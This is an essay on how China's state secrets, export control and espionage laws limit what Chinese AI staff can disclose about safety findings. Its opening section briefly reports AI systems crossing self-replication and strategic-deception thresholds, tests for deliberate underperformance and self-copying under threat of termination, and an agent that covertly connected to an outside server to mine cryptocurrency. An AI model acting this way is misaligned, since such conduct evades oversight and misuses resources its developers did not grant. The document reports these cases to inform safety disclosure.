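# China's state secrets and export control laws as limits on what Chinese AI staff can disclose

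## What AI staff might disclose and which Chinese laws apply

China's state secrets and export control laws limit what people may say about sensitive information and technology, and to whom. The legislature passed the first Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it for the second time in February 2024, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Both laws cover much more than AI, but they bind the staff of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so they matter to an employee who learns that a model may be dangerous and wonders whom to tell.

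Such an employee has a safety finding, meaning information that suggests an AI system, or the conduct of the company developing it, could cause serious harm.

### Kinds of safety finding

Many safety findings come from dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can perform tasks useful to an attacker or shows signs of escaping human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes such results. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven risk areas and used "yellow lines" as early warnings. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but several reasoning models crossed those for self-replication and strategic deception. An updated edition (2026) includes tests of whether a model can find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols and whether it deliberately underperforms when evaluated. A new scenario tests whether a model repeatedly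 threatened with termination tries to copy itself to other machines.

Other developers keep such results private. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the results. A DeepSeek employee who had seen them would hold much the same sort of information that the Shanghai laboratory puts online.

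An incident record describes something that has already happened. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba team, is unusually frank about one such incident. During training, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside server and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either. The team worked this out from firewall alerts and training logs and chose to publish it. If it had not, everyone on the project would have held an unpublished safety finding in those alerts and logs.

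AI staff might disclose that a developer skipped an assessment or changed its figures. In March 2025, scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences revised their proposal for a Chinese AI law. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Article 70 of the revised draft would protect people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations such as deliberately distorted assessment results. The draft is expert advice and has no legal force.

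A company can easily deny a bare claim that its model helps with pathogen work, so an employee may also want to hand over proof, such as test transcripts, source code or the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone with enough computing power to run it. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of finished models, so weights are mainly sensitive when the model is unreleased. Handing over this kind of proof also transfers technology, and sometimes the hazard itself, since a transcript of a model fixing errors in a dangerous protocol is also a set of instructions.

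### Concerns that involve no breach of law

China requires checks before a model reaches the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public-facing AI services, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Providers whose models could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risk categories, but it is recommended rather than mandatory.

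Chinese policy documents, notably the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, mention the risks that AI could escape human control or help with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues judge that the rules mainly target content and security harms, and they urge regulators to start requiring tests for catastrophic risk. By their account of the rules as of about early 2026, a developer could release a model without checking whether it makes pathogens easier to create, and break no rule. That developer might still be breaking the voluntary commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024 to assess models before making them public.

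The same gap exists elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an American example in which a company deploys a model even though internal tests show that, after a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. A tester who objects has found a grave risk, but the company has quite possibly broken no law.

An official can investigate a report that a developer falsified a filing, but may have no rule to enforce if the report says only that a lawful release was reckless. Even when a company releases a risky model legally, an employee who reveals the test result to the wrong person can commit an offence. The opening definitions in the secrecy and export laws depend on what the information is and where it goes, and they contain no exception for a true warning about public safety. The secrets law does say that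 matters which laws and regulations require people to disclose "shall be lawfully disclosed", but that helps little where no rule requires anyone to publish a catastrophic-risk test.

### What the information is, who receives it and where the speaker is

Three facts decide most of the legal question: the nature of the information, the recipient and the speaker's location.

Which laws apply depends first on the type of information, because several cover only defined classes. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that authorities have designated through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. It lists science and technology among the fields covered. Work secrets are a lower category, covering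 information that state organs and related units hold and whose leak would have certain adverse effects. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets the work-secret provision as applying to government bodies, not to businesses or the general public. Chinese criminal law also protects "intelligence", a much less clearly defined category of unpublished information that bears on national security and interests, whether or not anyone has classified it.

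The laws that apply to a disclosure depend on the form of the finding as well as its subject. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a company's safety processes, which might be trade secrets, from the results of those processes, such as a finding of substantial risk, which might not be. The paper is about American law, but the distinction is useful in China too. An employee could report in one sentence that a model gave usable help with a pathogen protocol. Sharing the test code, full transcripts and weights would convey the same finding but also disclose a great deal of technical content, and each addition may make another law apply.

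Wilson and colleagues divide the recipients of a disclosure into the employer, government bodies and the public, which includes the press and all other outsiders. Chinese law makes it necessary to split that last group into the Chinese public and foreign parties. Telling the employer usually raises the fewest secrecy problems, since the company normally has the information already, although colleagues without clearance are not allowed to hear a state secret. But the employer may not listen. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an average of 0.0 and Alibaba 0.5, against 4.9 for Google, the highest scorer. A zero may partly reflect policies that outsiders cannot see. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no public record of whistleblower cases at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which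 could mean that staff had few concerns or that few dared to voice them.

Disclosures to Chinese authorities, journalists and foreign parties raise different legal issues. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) applies to controlled items, a term that covers certain goods, technologies and services as well as "technical materials and other data" about them. Sending a controlled item out of China counts as an export, and so does a Chinese citizen giving one to a foreigner. On that wording, the foreigner could be a colleague in the same Shanghai office. A post on an open website reaches both the Chinese public and foreign parties, so the two audiences are hard to separate in practice.

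Leaving China may not free a Chinese citizen from either law. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service, explains that the law covers transfers by Chinese citizens to foreigners anywhere in the world. The secrets law places its duty on all citizens, without mentioning where they live. Location does affect how easily the Chinese authorities can enforce these duties, and staff still in China may be unable to leave. Some need approval before they travel abroad, and an authority can impose an exit ban, a formal decision that border officers enforce.

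### How Chinese rules rank

The rules that bind AI staff in China differ in legal rank. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* puts the Constitution first, then laws, then regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet) together with the top courts' interpretations, then ministry and local rules. The secrets law and the Export Control Law are both in the second tier. The State Council adds detail by regulation. For example, Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) reports a 74-article decree that took effect in September 2024. The CAC's Interim Measures and the technology export catalogue are both at ministry level. In the catalogue, the commerce and science ministries list prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which exporters may send abroad only with a licence.

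The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out what rules at each of these ranks can do. Only a law can create a crime, and the legislature may not delegate that power to the State Council. A ministry may not add to citizens' obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. The catalogue therefore cannot make a disclosure criminal by itself, but it can determine which technologies fall under a licensing duty that a law has already created. It may therefore determine whether an engineer needs a licence to disclose model code.

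Ministry rules also have equal authority, each within its own field, and the State Council decides when they conflict. The CAC's acceptance of a model is therefore not permission to send its weights abroad. In October 2026, the ministries proposed adding AI entries to the catalogue, but new rules do not normally apply to past conduct. These principles do not give an individual a quick remedy, because the State Council holds the power to change or annul a rule that exceeds a ministry's authority.

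### The agencies

Of the four bodies that matter most, only the CAC has AI services as a central part of its work. It handles model registration and security assessments, so a complaint that a developer cheated on an assessment would naturally go there.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export licences and, with the science ministry, the catalogue. According to a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's regulations on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) make the State Council's commerce department responsible for controlling their export. Under the Export Control Law, an exporter who cannot tell whether an item is controlled may ask the export control authorities, who must answer in a timely manner. This procedure suits a company's compliance office better than a worried engineer acting alone.

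The National Administration of State Secrets Protection runs secrecy work nationwide under the Communist Party's leadership. One of its officials explained the 2024 revision of the state secrets law in China Daily's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets*. Alone or with other central bodies, the administration defines what counts as a state secret and at which of three levels. It does not regulate the safety of AI models, and its concern with a safety finding would be whether someone had leaked a secret.

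The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, responsible for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, intelligence and other material related to national security. The ministry's head, Chen Yixin, has also taken an interest in AI. According to AI Safety in China, he warned of growing technological safety risks in an April 2025 essay on national security and called for stronger risk assessment. Such official concern gives the state a reason to want safety findings, but it also makes those findings look more like national security information when staff share them abroad.

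Put as questions that an employee could ask before speaking, the main instruments are these:

| Law or rule | Question to settle | Main body |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Has an authority designated this information a state secret? | National Administration of State Secrets Protection |
| Work-secret provisions | Does the information belong to a state organ or related unit that keeps it internal? | The organ or unit concerned |
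| Criminal Law and Counterespionage Law | Does the information bear on national security, even if unclassified, and would a foreign party receive it? | Ministry of State Security |
| Trade secret, data security and vulnerability rules | Does the material include the employer's confidential know-how, protected data or an unpatched software flaw? | Several regulators and the courts |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Does the material include a controlled item or technical data about one, and would it leave China or reach a foreigner? | MOFCOM, with military authorities for some items |
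| Technology export catalogue | Would the disclosure transfer a prohibited or restricted technology abroad? | MOFCOM and the science ministry |
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Did the developer owe a security assessment, and did it carry one out honestly? | CAC |

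## How information becomes a state secret

Information becomes a state secret in China when a person with legal authority classifies it. Article 2 of the Guarding State Secrets Law includes this step in its definition of a state secret. On a plain reading, a test result is not a state secret merely because it is alarming or officials would prefer to keep it quiet.

China's State Secrets Law, its implementing regulations and the secrecy administration's classification rules set out how information becomes a state secret. The revised law took effect on 1 May 2024. NPC Observer's *保守国家秘密法（修订）* shows it alongside the 2010 version, and JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation updated in March 2026, lists no later revision. The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), took effect on 1 September 2024. The classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025),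 have applied since 1 May 2025.

### Subject areas, lists and levels

Article 13 of the law lists seven fields in which officials must classify a matter if its leak might harm national security and interests. They are major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, security work and criminal investigation, and anything else the secrecy administration decides on. An AI safety finding could easily fall under science and technology, but the article covers only "secrets concerning science and technology", so being in that field does little to establish that the finding is a state secret.

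Article 15 gives each line of work its own "scope of secrets", and the Central Military Commission draws up the one for military matters. According to the secrecy administration's 2025 rules, each scope includes a catalogue of specific secret matters that lists the level, duration and permitted recipients of each. An official classifies information by matching it to an entry in the catalogue, and Article 27 of the rules forbids assigning a higher or lower level than the entry gives.

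An algorithm can be a state secret, and the reason need not be military. Mapping offers a rare public example. gov.cn's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录* (2020) lists the algorithms and parameters that the state has approved for processing geographic data to protect secrets. They are classified at the middle level with no end date, and only custodians approved by the Ministry of Natural Resources may know them. The rules behind the catalogue, *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020) from the Ministry of Natural Resources and the secrecy administration, include damage to China's core mapping technology as a ground for classification at the lowest level.

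Some entries in this public catalogue are blank. Article 15 requires publication only within the "relevant scope", meaning among those concerned, and the 2025 rules allow a list itself to be secret. An AI engineer may therefore be unable to check whether an entry covers a particular piece of work.

Science and technology have their own list, and the *科学技术保密规定* (2015), issued by the science ministry and the secrecy administration, gives the general grounds for it. Article 9 covers matters whose leak could weaken defence and policing, reduce China's scientific competitiveness, hold back long-term development, or damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations. The competitiveness ground is broad enough to cover an unpublished training method. Article 11 excludes information already public in China or abroad, information whose spread is hard to control, and technology that is not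 internationally competitive and has no bearing on defence or policing.

English translations disagree about what to call the lower two of the three secrecy levels, so the Chinese terms are the safer guide.

| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Normal maximum duration | Bodies with original power to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
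| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city |
| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and city |

Under the 2015 science rules, officials should not normally classify science and technology at the top secrecy level unless a leak would do especially serious harm.

### Who may classify

Within an authorised body, the person handling the matter proposes a secrecy level, a duration and a set of recipients. The head of the body, or a person the head has designated, then approves the proposal under Article 16 of the law. The 2025 rules require a written record that names both people and gives the basis for the decision.

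A private company has no power of its own to classify information as a state secret, but an authority can delegate that power. The 2025 rules allow delegation to a body that has produced an average of at least six listed secrets a year over the past three years. An authority can also delegate the power over specific matters to a body that carries out its classified work. The delegation must be in writing and normally lasts no more than five years, and the recipient cannot delegate the power further.

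Article 17 of the law gives the national and provincial secrecy administrations a special power to delegate classification decisions where ordinary delegation is impossible. The 2025 rules give the example of a body with no superior or no clear supervising ministry, and a private AI company could fit that description. WilmerHale, a law firm, finds the article particularly troubling, but reads it more broadly than the text supports. On its reading, higher authorities could hand classification decisions to lower-level bodies in special circumstances, such as when time is short, which would leave people unsure what is secret.

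An organisation without delegated power to classify information can still create a secret document, because it must carry over the classification of any secret material it works with to what it produces. The State Council's regulations apply this "derivative" classification to material that repeats, summarises, compiles or spells out an existing secret. Suppose a company with no power to classify original documents receives a secret military specification, and one of its engineers paraphrases it in a test report. The report takes on the specification's classification level.

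Under Article 29 of the 2025 rules, material from classified work should not inherit that work's classification if it does not summarise, compile or elaborate the secret content. For example, a general test of the same model reveals nothing about the military specification, so it should remain unclassified unless something else in it is secret.

Some information appears to meet the law's test but matches no entry in a list. Under Article 25 of the regulations, the body holding it must assign a provisional level, protect it, and refer it to the competent secrecy administration within ten working days. The administration then has another ten working days to decide. The 2025 rules contain a similar provision for data that become sensitive when combined. For example, a year of chatbot logs from many government agencies could raise the question of whether the collection is a state secret, even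 if each log is harmless on its own.

### Marking, duration and declassification

Article 22 of the law requires a secrecy mark on documents, storage media, equipment and products that contain or are state secrets, and forbids the mark on anything else. The standard mark shows the secrecy level and a star, followed by a duration, a release date or a condition for release. If an item cannot be marked, the classifying body must notify the permitted recipients in writing.

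A proper mark gives an employee clear warning that a document is secret, but a missing mark is weaker evidence that it is not, because the definition in Article 2 does not require one. Someone may have removed the mark from a copy, or the employer may have given written notice instead. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) argues that clearer labelling and annual reviews will make the scope of state secrets more certain, though it calls the definition "broad and vague". The argument seems fair for staff who receive documents through proper channels, but these measures are less helpful to someone who finds an unlabelled file on a shared drive.

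The maximum durations in the table apply unless another provision sets a different one. A list can keep something secret indefinitely, as with the mapping algorithms. Under the 2025 rules, if neither a classified document nor a notice states a duration, the normal maximum for the document's level applies.

Classifying bodies must review their secrets every year. A secret lapses when its term ends unless the body has already extended the term. The body must declassify it earlier if disclosure would no longer do harm. When a body decides that its work requires making a secret public, official publication declassifies it. A leak does not declassify a secret, although the 2015 science rules call for early declassification once a scientific secret has spread beyond remedy. The original classifier or its superior must make that decision, so an employee cannot safely repeat a classified finding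 just because it has appeared on a foreign website.

### When a private AI developer holds state secrets

Defence and government contracts are the most obvious source of state secrets. Article 42 of the law requires a state body that commissions classified work to sign a confidentiality agreement with the company. Article 41 also requires a secrecy qualification for some work, including weapons research and the integration of classified information systems. The State Council's regulations generally require companies doing classified business to have existed in China for at least a year, to have had no leak case in the past year, and to assign only Chinese nationals to that work. An AI developer would know that it had met these requirements, and the staff on the project should know too.

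Most of the secrecy rules for state-funded research concern projects that the state has designated as classified, and public money does not by itself make a project secret. The 2015 science rules tell organisations to consider classification when they plan a programme, approve a project, evaluate its results and accept the finished work. On a classified project, secrecy undertakings run from the funding body to the host organisation, then to the project leader and the individual researchers. The organisation must also review papers, patents and exchanges with foreigners in advance.

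The Ministry of Science and Technology's standard for grading project reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, has an open grade, a restricted grade and the three state-secret levels. The restricted grade covers technical know-how or sensitive information whose circulation should be limited for a time. A researcher may have good reason not to publish a restricted report, but the grade does not mean that the report contains a state secret.

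A regulator could also give a developer classified material, such as a secret account of an attack on a power network, and ask whether the company's model could help somebody repeat the attack. Article 21 of the law requires the body concerned to limit access to the fewest people who need the secret, and to name them individually where possible. A test report that reproduced the attack would be as secret as the original account, but a one-line finding that the model performs well at cyber offence might not be, if it revealed nothing from that account.

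An ordinary internal safety test has none of these features. A company uses its own money and staff to test whether its commercial model helps with pathogen work, and reports the results to its managers. No authorised official has classified the results, and the company normally has no power to do so. Article 29 of the 2025 rules also prohibits classifying trade secrets as state secrets. If the model's weights are already public, anyone with the right skills can repeat the test, so an official would also struggle to argue that the state can control who knows the result.

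This conclusion is less certain for findings with an obvious security use. Article 15 of the 2015 science rules requires organisations and individuals to protect a matter that needs classification and submit it to a competent authority. If a developer found that its unreleased model could reliably break into software used across the Chinese government, it might reasonably think that a leak would weaken national defence and submit the finding to the authority. Its staff would then have to protect the finding while they waited for an answer. A report that managers had falsified an assessment would be much harder to fit under any of these grounds, unless it reproduced classified content as evidence.

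### Classification after the fact

Lawyers still worry that the authorities might classify information after somebody has shared it. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) says companies sending information abroad generally review it cautiously because of "the possibility of retroactive designation".

Article 17 of the regulations requires a body to classify a secret when it arises, and a matter that has not gone through a legal procedure does not meet the definition in Article 2. But under Article 53 of the law, the body investigating a leak can ask the national or provincial secrecy administration for an appraisal of whether the leaked information was a state secret, and at what level. The regulations give the administration 30 days, which can be extended by another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts.

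If appraisers check whether information matches an entry in a list, they could call it a state secret even though nobody had treated it as one when it was disclosed. If they instead check whether an authorised person had classified it before the disclosure, the appraisal only confirms an earlier decision. The regulations direct appraisers to apply the secrecy laws and the lists, but do not expressly require proof of an earlier decision. The regulations name only investigating and judicial bodies as applicants, and give the accused no right to request an appraisal.

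The best-known example of the danger is Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist who arranged the purchase of an oil-industry database for the American consultancy IHS. State security officers detained him in 2007, and a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison in July 2010. According to press reports at the time, the database gave the locations of more than 30,000 oil and gas wells belonging to a state oil company. His defence argued that such data were commonly traded in the industry and that the authorities had classified the database only after the sale. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2011, and China released and deported him in 2015.

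The court tried Xue behind closed doors, so the claim that the data was unclassified at the time of the transfer rests largely on the defence's account. If that account is right, someone who transfers data before it is classified may still be punished for it. The case differs considerably from one about a private developer's safety test, because the data described the assets of a state company in a strategic industry, the buyer was foreign, and the events took place under the original 1988 law. However, the criminal offence of supplying secrets abroad also covers unclassified intelligence, so a prosecutor may not need to prove classification.

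Baker McKenzie expects the 2024 revision to have little effect on the ordinary business of most multinationals, but advises high-tech companies to take more care. The law's text also suggests little effect on an employee who shares an ordinary test result. Given the Xue case, however, it is unwise to rely on the text alone when the recipient is foreign.

Article 26 of the regulations gives state bodies and organisations that handle secrets a separate way to dispute a classification before any leak. They can raise an objection with the body that classified the information, and then take the matter to the secrecy administration. Until the dispute is resolved, everyone must protect the information at the highest level that any party claims for it. An individual engineer who thinks a document is wrongly classified would have to persuade their employer to object.

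### Duties of classified staff

People in classified posts have duties beyond the general one that Article 5 of the law places on every citizen. The law divides these staff into core, important and general classified staff according to how much secret material their work involves. The status comes with the post, so an engineer at a company with a defence contract does not become classified staff simply by working in the same building as the people who carry out the contract.

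The employer must screen candidates before they start and may not put anyone who fails in a classified post. The text in NPC Observer's chart also requires training and a signed secrecy pledge. Since 2024, Article 43 has entitled staff to benefits or compensation under state rules when secrecy restricts their legal rights. The 2015 rules also require scientists to report to their employer's secrecy office before exchanges with foreigners, and to obtain a review before publishing a paper, applying for a patent or speaking at an academic event. An AI researcher on a classified project would need that review before giving a conference talk on model safety.

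Article 45 requires classified staff to obtain approval before leaving China. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The employer's personnel and secrecy offices first give their opinions, and then whoever has authority over the person's appointments and foreign travel decides. Classified staff must take secrecy training before the trip and report on their circumstances while abroad. Article 37 of the 2010 law already contained the approval requirement, although WilmerHale describes it as something that staff "now" face. Some AI staff who are not classified also need approval to travel, under other arrangements.

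A person who leaves a classified post enters a cooling-off period (*tuomiqi*), during which restrictions continue. Before leaving, the employee must return secret documents and devices, attend an exit talk and sign another pledge. The employer ends the person's access to classified systems and sets the length of the period, but neither the law nor the regulations specify a number of months. During the period, Article 46 bars the former employee from taking a job or going abroad in breach of the rules. The equivalent provision in the 2010 version restricted employment but did not mention travel.

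The duty to protect known secrets continues after the cooling-off period ends, so an engineer who resigns from a defence AI project in protest is still not free to describe its test results. If someone quits without permission or seriously breaks the rules during the cooling-off period, the employer must report to the secrecy administration, which can act with other authorities.

### What counts as a leak, and the administrative penalties

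A person can leak a secret without publishing it. The secrecy administration's *泄密案件查处办法*, rules on leak investigations that took effect in 2018, count it as a leak when someone who should not know a secret learns it, or when control over a secret is lost and nobody can show that outsiders did not see it. Sending a secret over the internet without approved protection also counts. An employee who emailed a classified test report to a personal account would already have leaked it under these rules, even if no journalist received it.

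Article 57 of the law lists the forbidden acts, including copying secrets illegally, discussing them in private correspondence, and taking or sending secret documents abroad without approval. The administrative penalties are disciplinary sanctions, which depend on how serious the case is, and confiscation of illegal gains. If a person is not subject to disciplinary sanctions and the conduct is not a crime, the secrecy administration presses the person's employer to deal with it. The law does not specify how, but a private employee could lose their job. Article 62 leaves crimes to criminal law.

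Authorities can warn companies that hold a secrecy qualification, confiscate their gains, or suspend their classified business, and in the worst cases can revoke the qualification. A company can therefore lose government work because of an employee's leak, which gives managers a reason to stop sensitive reports early.

The law also applies to online platforms. Article 34 requires network operators to stop transmitting information they suspect leaks state secrets, keep the records and report it to the authorities. An operator that fails to take remedial measures after a leak, or to cooperate with an investigation, can face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. The managers and staff directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Chinese platforms therefore have good reason to take down a post about a state AI project before anyone has established that it contains a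 secret.

### Public information and the public interest

The law limits what officials may classify. Article 5 of the implementing regulations forbids organisations to classify matters that Article 4 of the law requires to be public. The 2025 rules also prohibit classifying matters that need to be widely known or that need public participation. If such a matter is already secret, the classifying body must release it.

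A warning about a dangerous AI model might fit that description. If a widely used model had started giving users instructions for making a toxin, for example, the public would arguably need to know. But these provisions bind the bodies that classify information. They do not authorise an employee to decide that a classification is invalid and publish anyway. The secrecy administration can order a correction, and officials who wrongly classify information can face discipline if the consequences are serious.

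An employee could arguably report wrongful classification to the secrecy administration as a breach of the secrecy rules. Article 61 of the regulations requires the administration to accept citizens' reports of suspected violations and protect the lawful rights of those who make them. The regulations also provide rewards for promptly reporting people who leak secrets, but they contain nothing comparable for someone who leaks a secret to prevent harm.

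None of the State Secrets Law's 65 articles offers a public-interest defence, even to someone whose employer had ignored a warning. WilmerHale notes that the general duty of secrecy in Article 5 has no exception for dissent or protest. Article 57 ties discipline to the circumstances, so an official might choose a lighter sanction for someone with good motives, but only after finding them at fault.

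Hong Kong's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, also passed in 2024, does contain a disclosure defence. Winston & Strawn note that the ordinance covers the secrets of both mainland China and Hong Kong, and makes it an offence to unlawfully acquire, possess or disclose them. A person accused of unlawful disclosure can argue that the purpose was to reveal a serious threat to public order, public safety or public health, or a serious failure in the lawful working of government. The disclosure must go no further than necessary, and the public interest in it must "manifestly" outweigh the public interest in withholding the information. A short warning about a model that helped people make pathogens would have a better chance under this test than releasing the full transcripts. The defence is part of Hong Kong law, so an engineer in Shenzhen could not use it in a mainland court.

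## Work secrets and unclassified information about national security

Unclassified information may still be a work secret or "intelligence". The difference matters most when the recipient is foreign, because supplying intelligence abroad is a crime.

### What Article 64 covers

Article 64 of the State Secrets Law, added in 2024, requires "organs and units" to protect matters that are not state secrets if they produced or obtained them while performing their functions and a leak would cause "certain adverse effects". They must do so under management rules for work secrets, which the article leaves to separate legislation.

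The word "obtained" matters to AI companies because regulators obtain a lot of information from them. A security assessment that a developer files with the CAC could become one of the CAC's work secrets, although Article 64 does not prohibit the developer from discussing its own copy.

The article does not say who or what must suffer the adverse effects. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, a chart comparing versions of the law, shows that the October 2023 draft was more specific. Under that draft, a leak had to obstruct the body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest, and the body had to designate the matter as a work secret. The final text has a looser test of harm and no express duty to designate. It also requires no mark or end date, so an outsider may be unable to recognise a work secret.

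Article 7 defines "organs and units" as state organs and units involved with state secrets. A private company with a classified defence contract could be one of these units, but a company that only sells a commercial chatbot probably is not, even though the CAC regulates it.

Legislators added the promise of separate rules on the day the law passed, at a committee's proposal. According to committee reports that Geopolitechs reproduces in English, some members had pointed out that work secrets are not state secrets and therefore need their own management rules.

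No national rules on work secrets appear to be public as of early October 2026. Such rules may exist as an internal document, since China does not publish everything that governs secrecy work. The Henan provincial government's secrecy rules, *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, require organs and units to protect work secrets under "relevant state provisions" but do not name any. The omission is weak evidence that the drafters had no published national rules to cite.

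Henan's rules also require a body to designate a declassified state secret as a work secret if it meets the test for one. Publishing it then requires the consent of the body that originally classified it. An engineer in Henan who waits for a secrecy term to run out may therefore find the information still restricted. The rules contain no separate penalty for leaking a work secret.

### Where the term comes from

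Work secrets were part of Chinese law long before 2024. Geopolitechs traces them to the Civil Servant Law of 2005, which required civil servants to keep state secrets and work secrets and forbade them to disclose either. The 2018 revision keeps both rules.

The 2020 law on sanctions for public officials covers more people than the earlier statute, because it counts managers at state-owned companies and public research institutes as public officials. Authorities can discipline an official whose leak of a work secret has bad consequences, with penalties from a warning to dismissal. The director of a state AI laboratory could therefore face discipline for such a leak, but an engineer at a private developer would normally fall outside both laws.

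Geopolitechs compares work secrets with "controlled unclassified information" in the United States, a label for sensitive government material that is not classified. The comparison explains why a government would want such a category, but not what happens when the information reaches a private company.

### The narrow and broad readings

Geopolitechs reads Article 64 narrowly, as a rule about how the state manages its own information. The wording supports this reading well, since the article places its duty on organs and units and sits among the law's supplementary provisions. By contrast, Article 8 of the Counterespionage Law requires every citizen and organisation to keep the counterespionage work secrets they know. Legislators could evidently have written a similarly broad duty into Article 64, but they did not.

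However, Geopolitechs is wrong to separate government from business, because the definition in Article 7 depends on whether an organisation handles state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise groups companies that have access to state secrets with government agencies. Such a company would still have to acquire the information while "performing its functions", a phrase that suits a public authority better than a business.

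The Ministry of State Security seems to expect people to keep work secrets after they leave their jobs. Its notice *涉密人员换工作，要注意点啥？* (2026), about classified staff who change employers, warns that neither state secrets nor work secrets lapse when employment ends. But all the documents in its examples were classified, including two secret documents that a man failed to hand over when he left a company that does classified work. The notice also cites no provision for a lasting duty over work secrets, and the lasting duty in Article 46 of the State Secrets Law covers only state secrets.

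On the broad reading, Article 64's vagueness creates a risk for anyone who deals with state bodies. Morrison Foerster warns that information a company acquires in ordinary business may be a work secret, especially if it relates to government agencies, state-owned companies or sensitive sectors. The firm suggests that multinationals grade the data they receive from these sources by sensitivity and store it in China where possible. Winston & Strawn also finds "work secret" poorly defined, but expects companies only to adjust how they review information before sending it abroad.

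This is cautious advice to clients, and neither firm identifies a provision that punishes a private recipient for passing on a work secret. Article 57 of the State Secrets Law has a catch-all for "other" breaches of the law, which might apply to an organ or unit that neglects its duty, but a company outside that definition has no duty under Article 64 to breach.

Article 5 does not appear to extend citizens' duty of secrecy to work secrets. The 2010 version said that citizens had a duty to guard state secrets, while the 2024 version says only that they have a duty of *baomi*, or "secrecy", which could include work secrets if read in isolation. But Article 3 introduces *baomi* as an abbreviation for guarding state secrets, so the new wording seems to be a shorter way of stating the same duty.

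The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, if it is extended to companies that handle state secrets. The broad reading is still useful to an employee deciding how much risk to take, because an official who wants to treat a leak as serious can take advantage of the category's loose definition.

### Two examples from a private lab

Suppose the CAC gives a private developer the unpublished criteria it uses to score a model's answers. For the CAC, the criteria are probably a work secret, since a leak would help other companies train their models to pass the test. On the narrow reading, the CAC must protect the criteria, but an engineer at the developer has no duty under Article 64, though a confidentiality agreement with the CAC or the employer may still apply. On the broad reading, the engineer should treat the criteria as protected as soon as the developer receives them.

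The engineer could often report a safety finding without revealing the criteria. For example, "Our model failed the regulator's test and we released it anyway" describes what the company did. Including the test questions would add proof but also reveal the regulator's internal material.

It is harder to tell whether a state laboratory's evaluation results are work secrets. The laboratory may be a public research institution rather than a state organ, and if so, it counts as a "unit" only if it is involved with state secrets. If it is, results from testing models for a ministry could be work secrets. On the narrow reading of Article 64, a private company's employee who received them would have no clear duty under that article, but laboratory staff who passed them on without permission might face discipline.

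The private employee's position also depends on whose model the laboratory tested. If the results concern the employer's model, the company could repeat the test and describe its own findings. If they compare several companies' models or reveal weaknesses in government systems, the employee would be disclosing information the company could not have produced alone.

China's Criminal Law has no offence of leaking a work secret as such, so these distinctions mostly affect who must protect the information and who can be disciplined. They offer much less protection to someone who sends it to a foreign recipient.

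### Supplying intelligence to a foreign recipient

Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to steal, spy out, buy or unlawfully supply state secrets or intelligence for an institution, organisation or person outside China. In Chinese legal usage, "outside" (*jingwai*) generally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The State Council's 2017 rules under the earlier Counterespionage Law also treated foreign organisations' branches in China and foreign nationals living there as "outside", so a foreign correspondent in Beijing could count as a recipient outside China.

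The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" in an interpretation that took effect in January 2001. It covers matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not be public under "relevant provisions".

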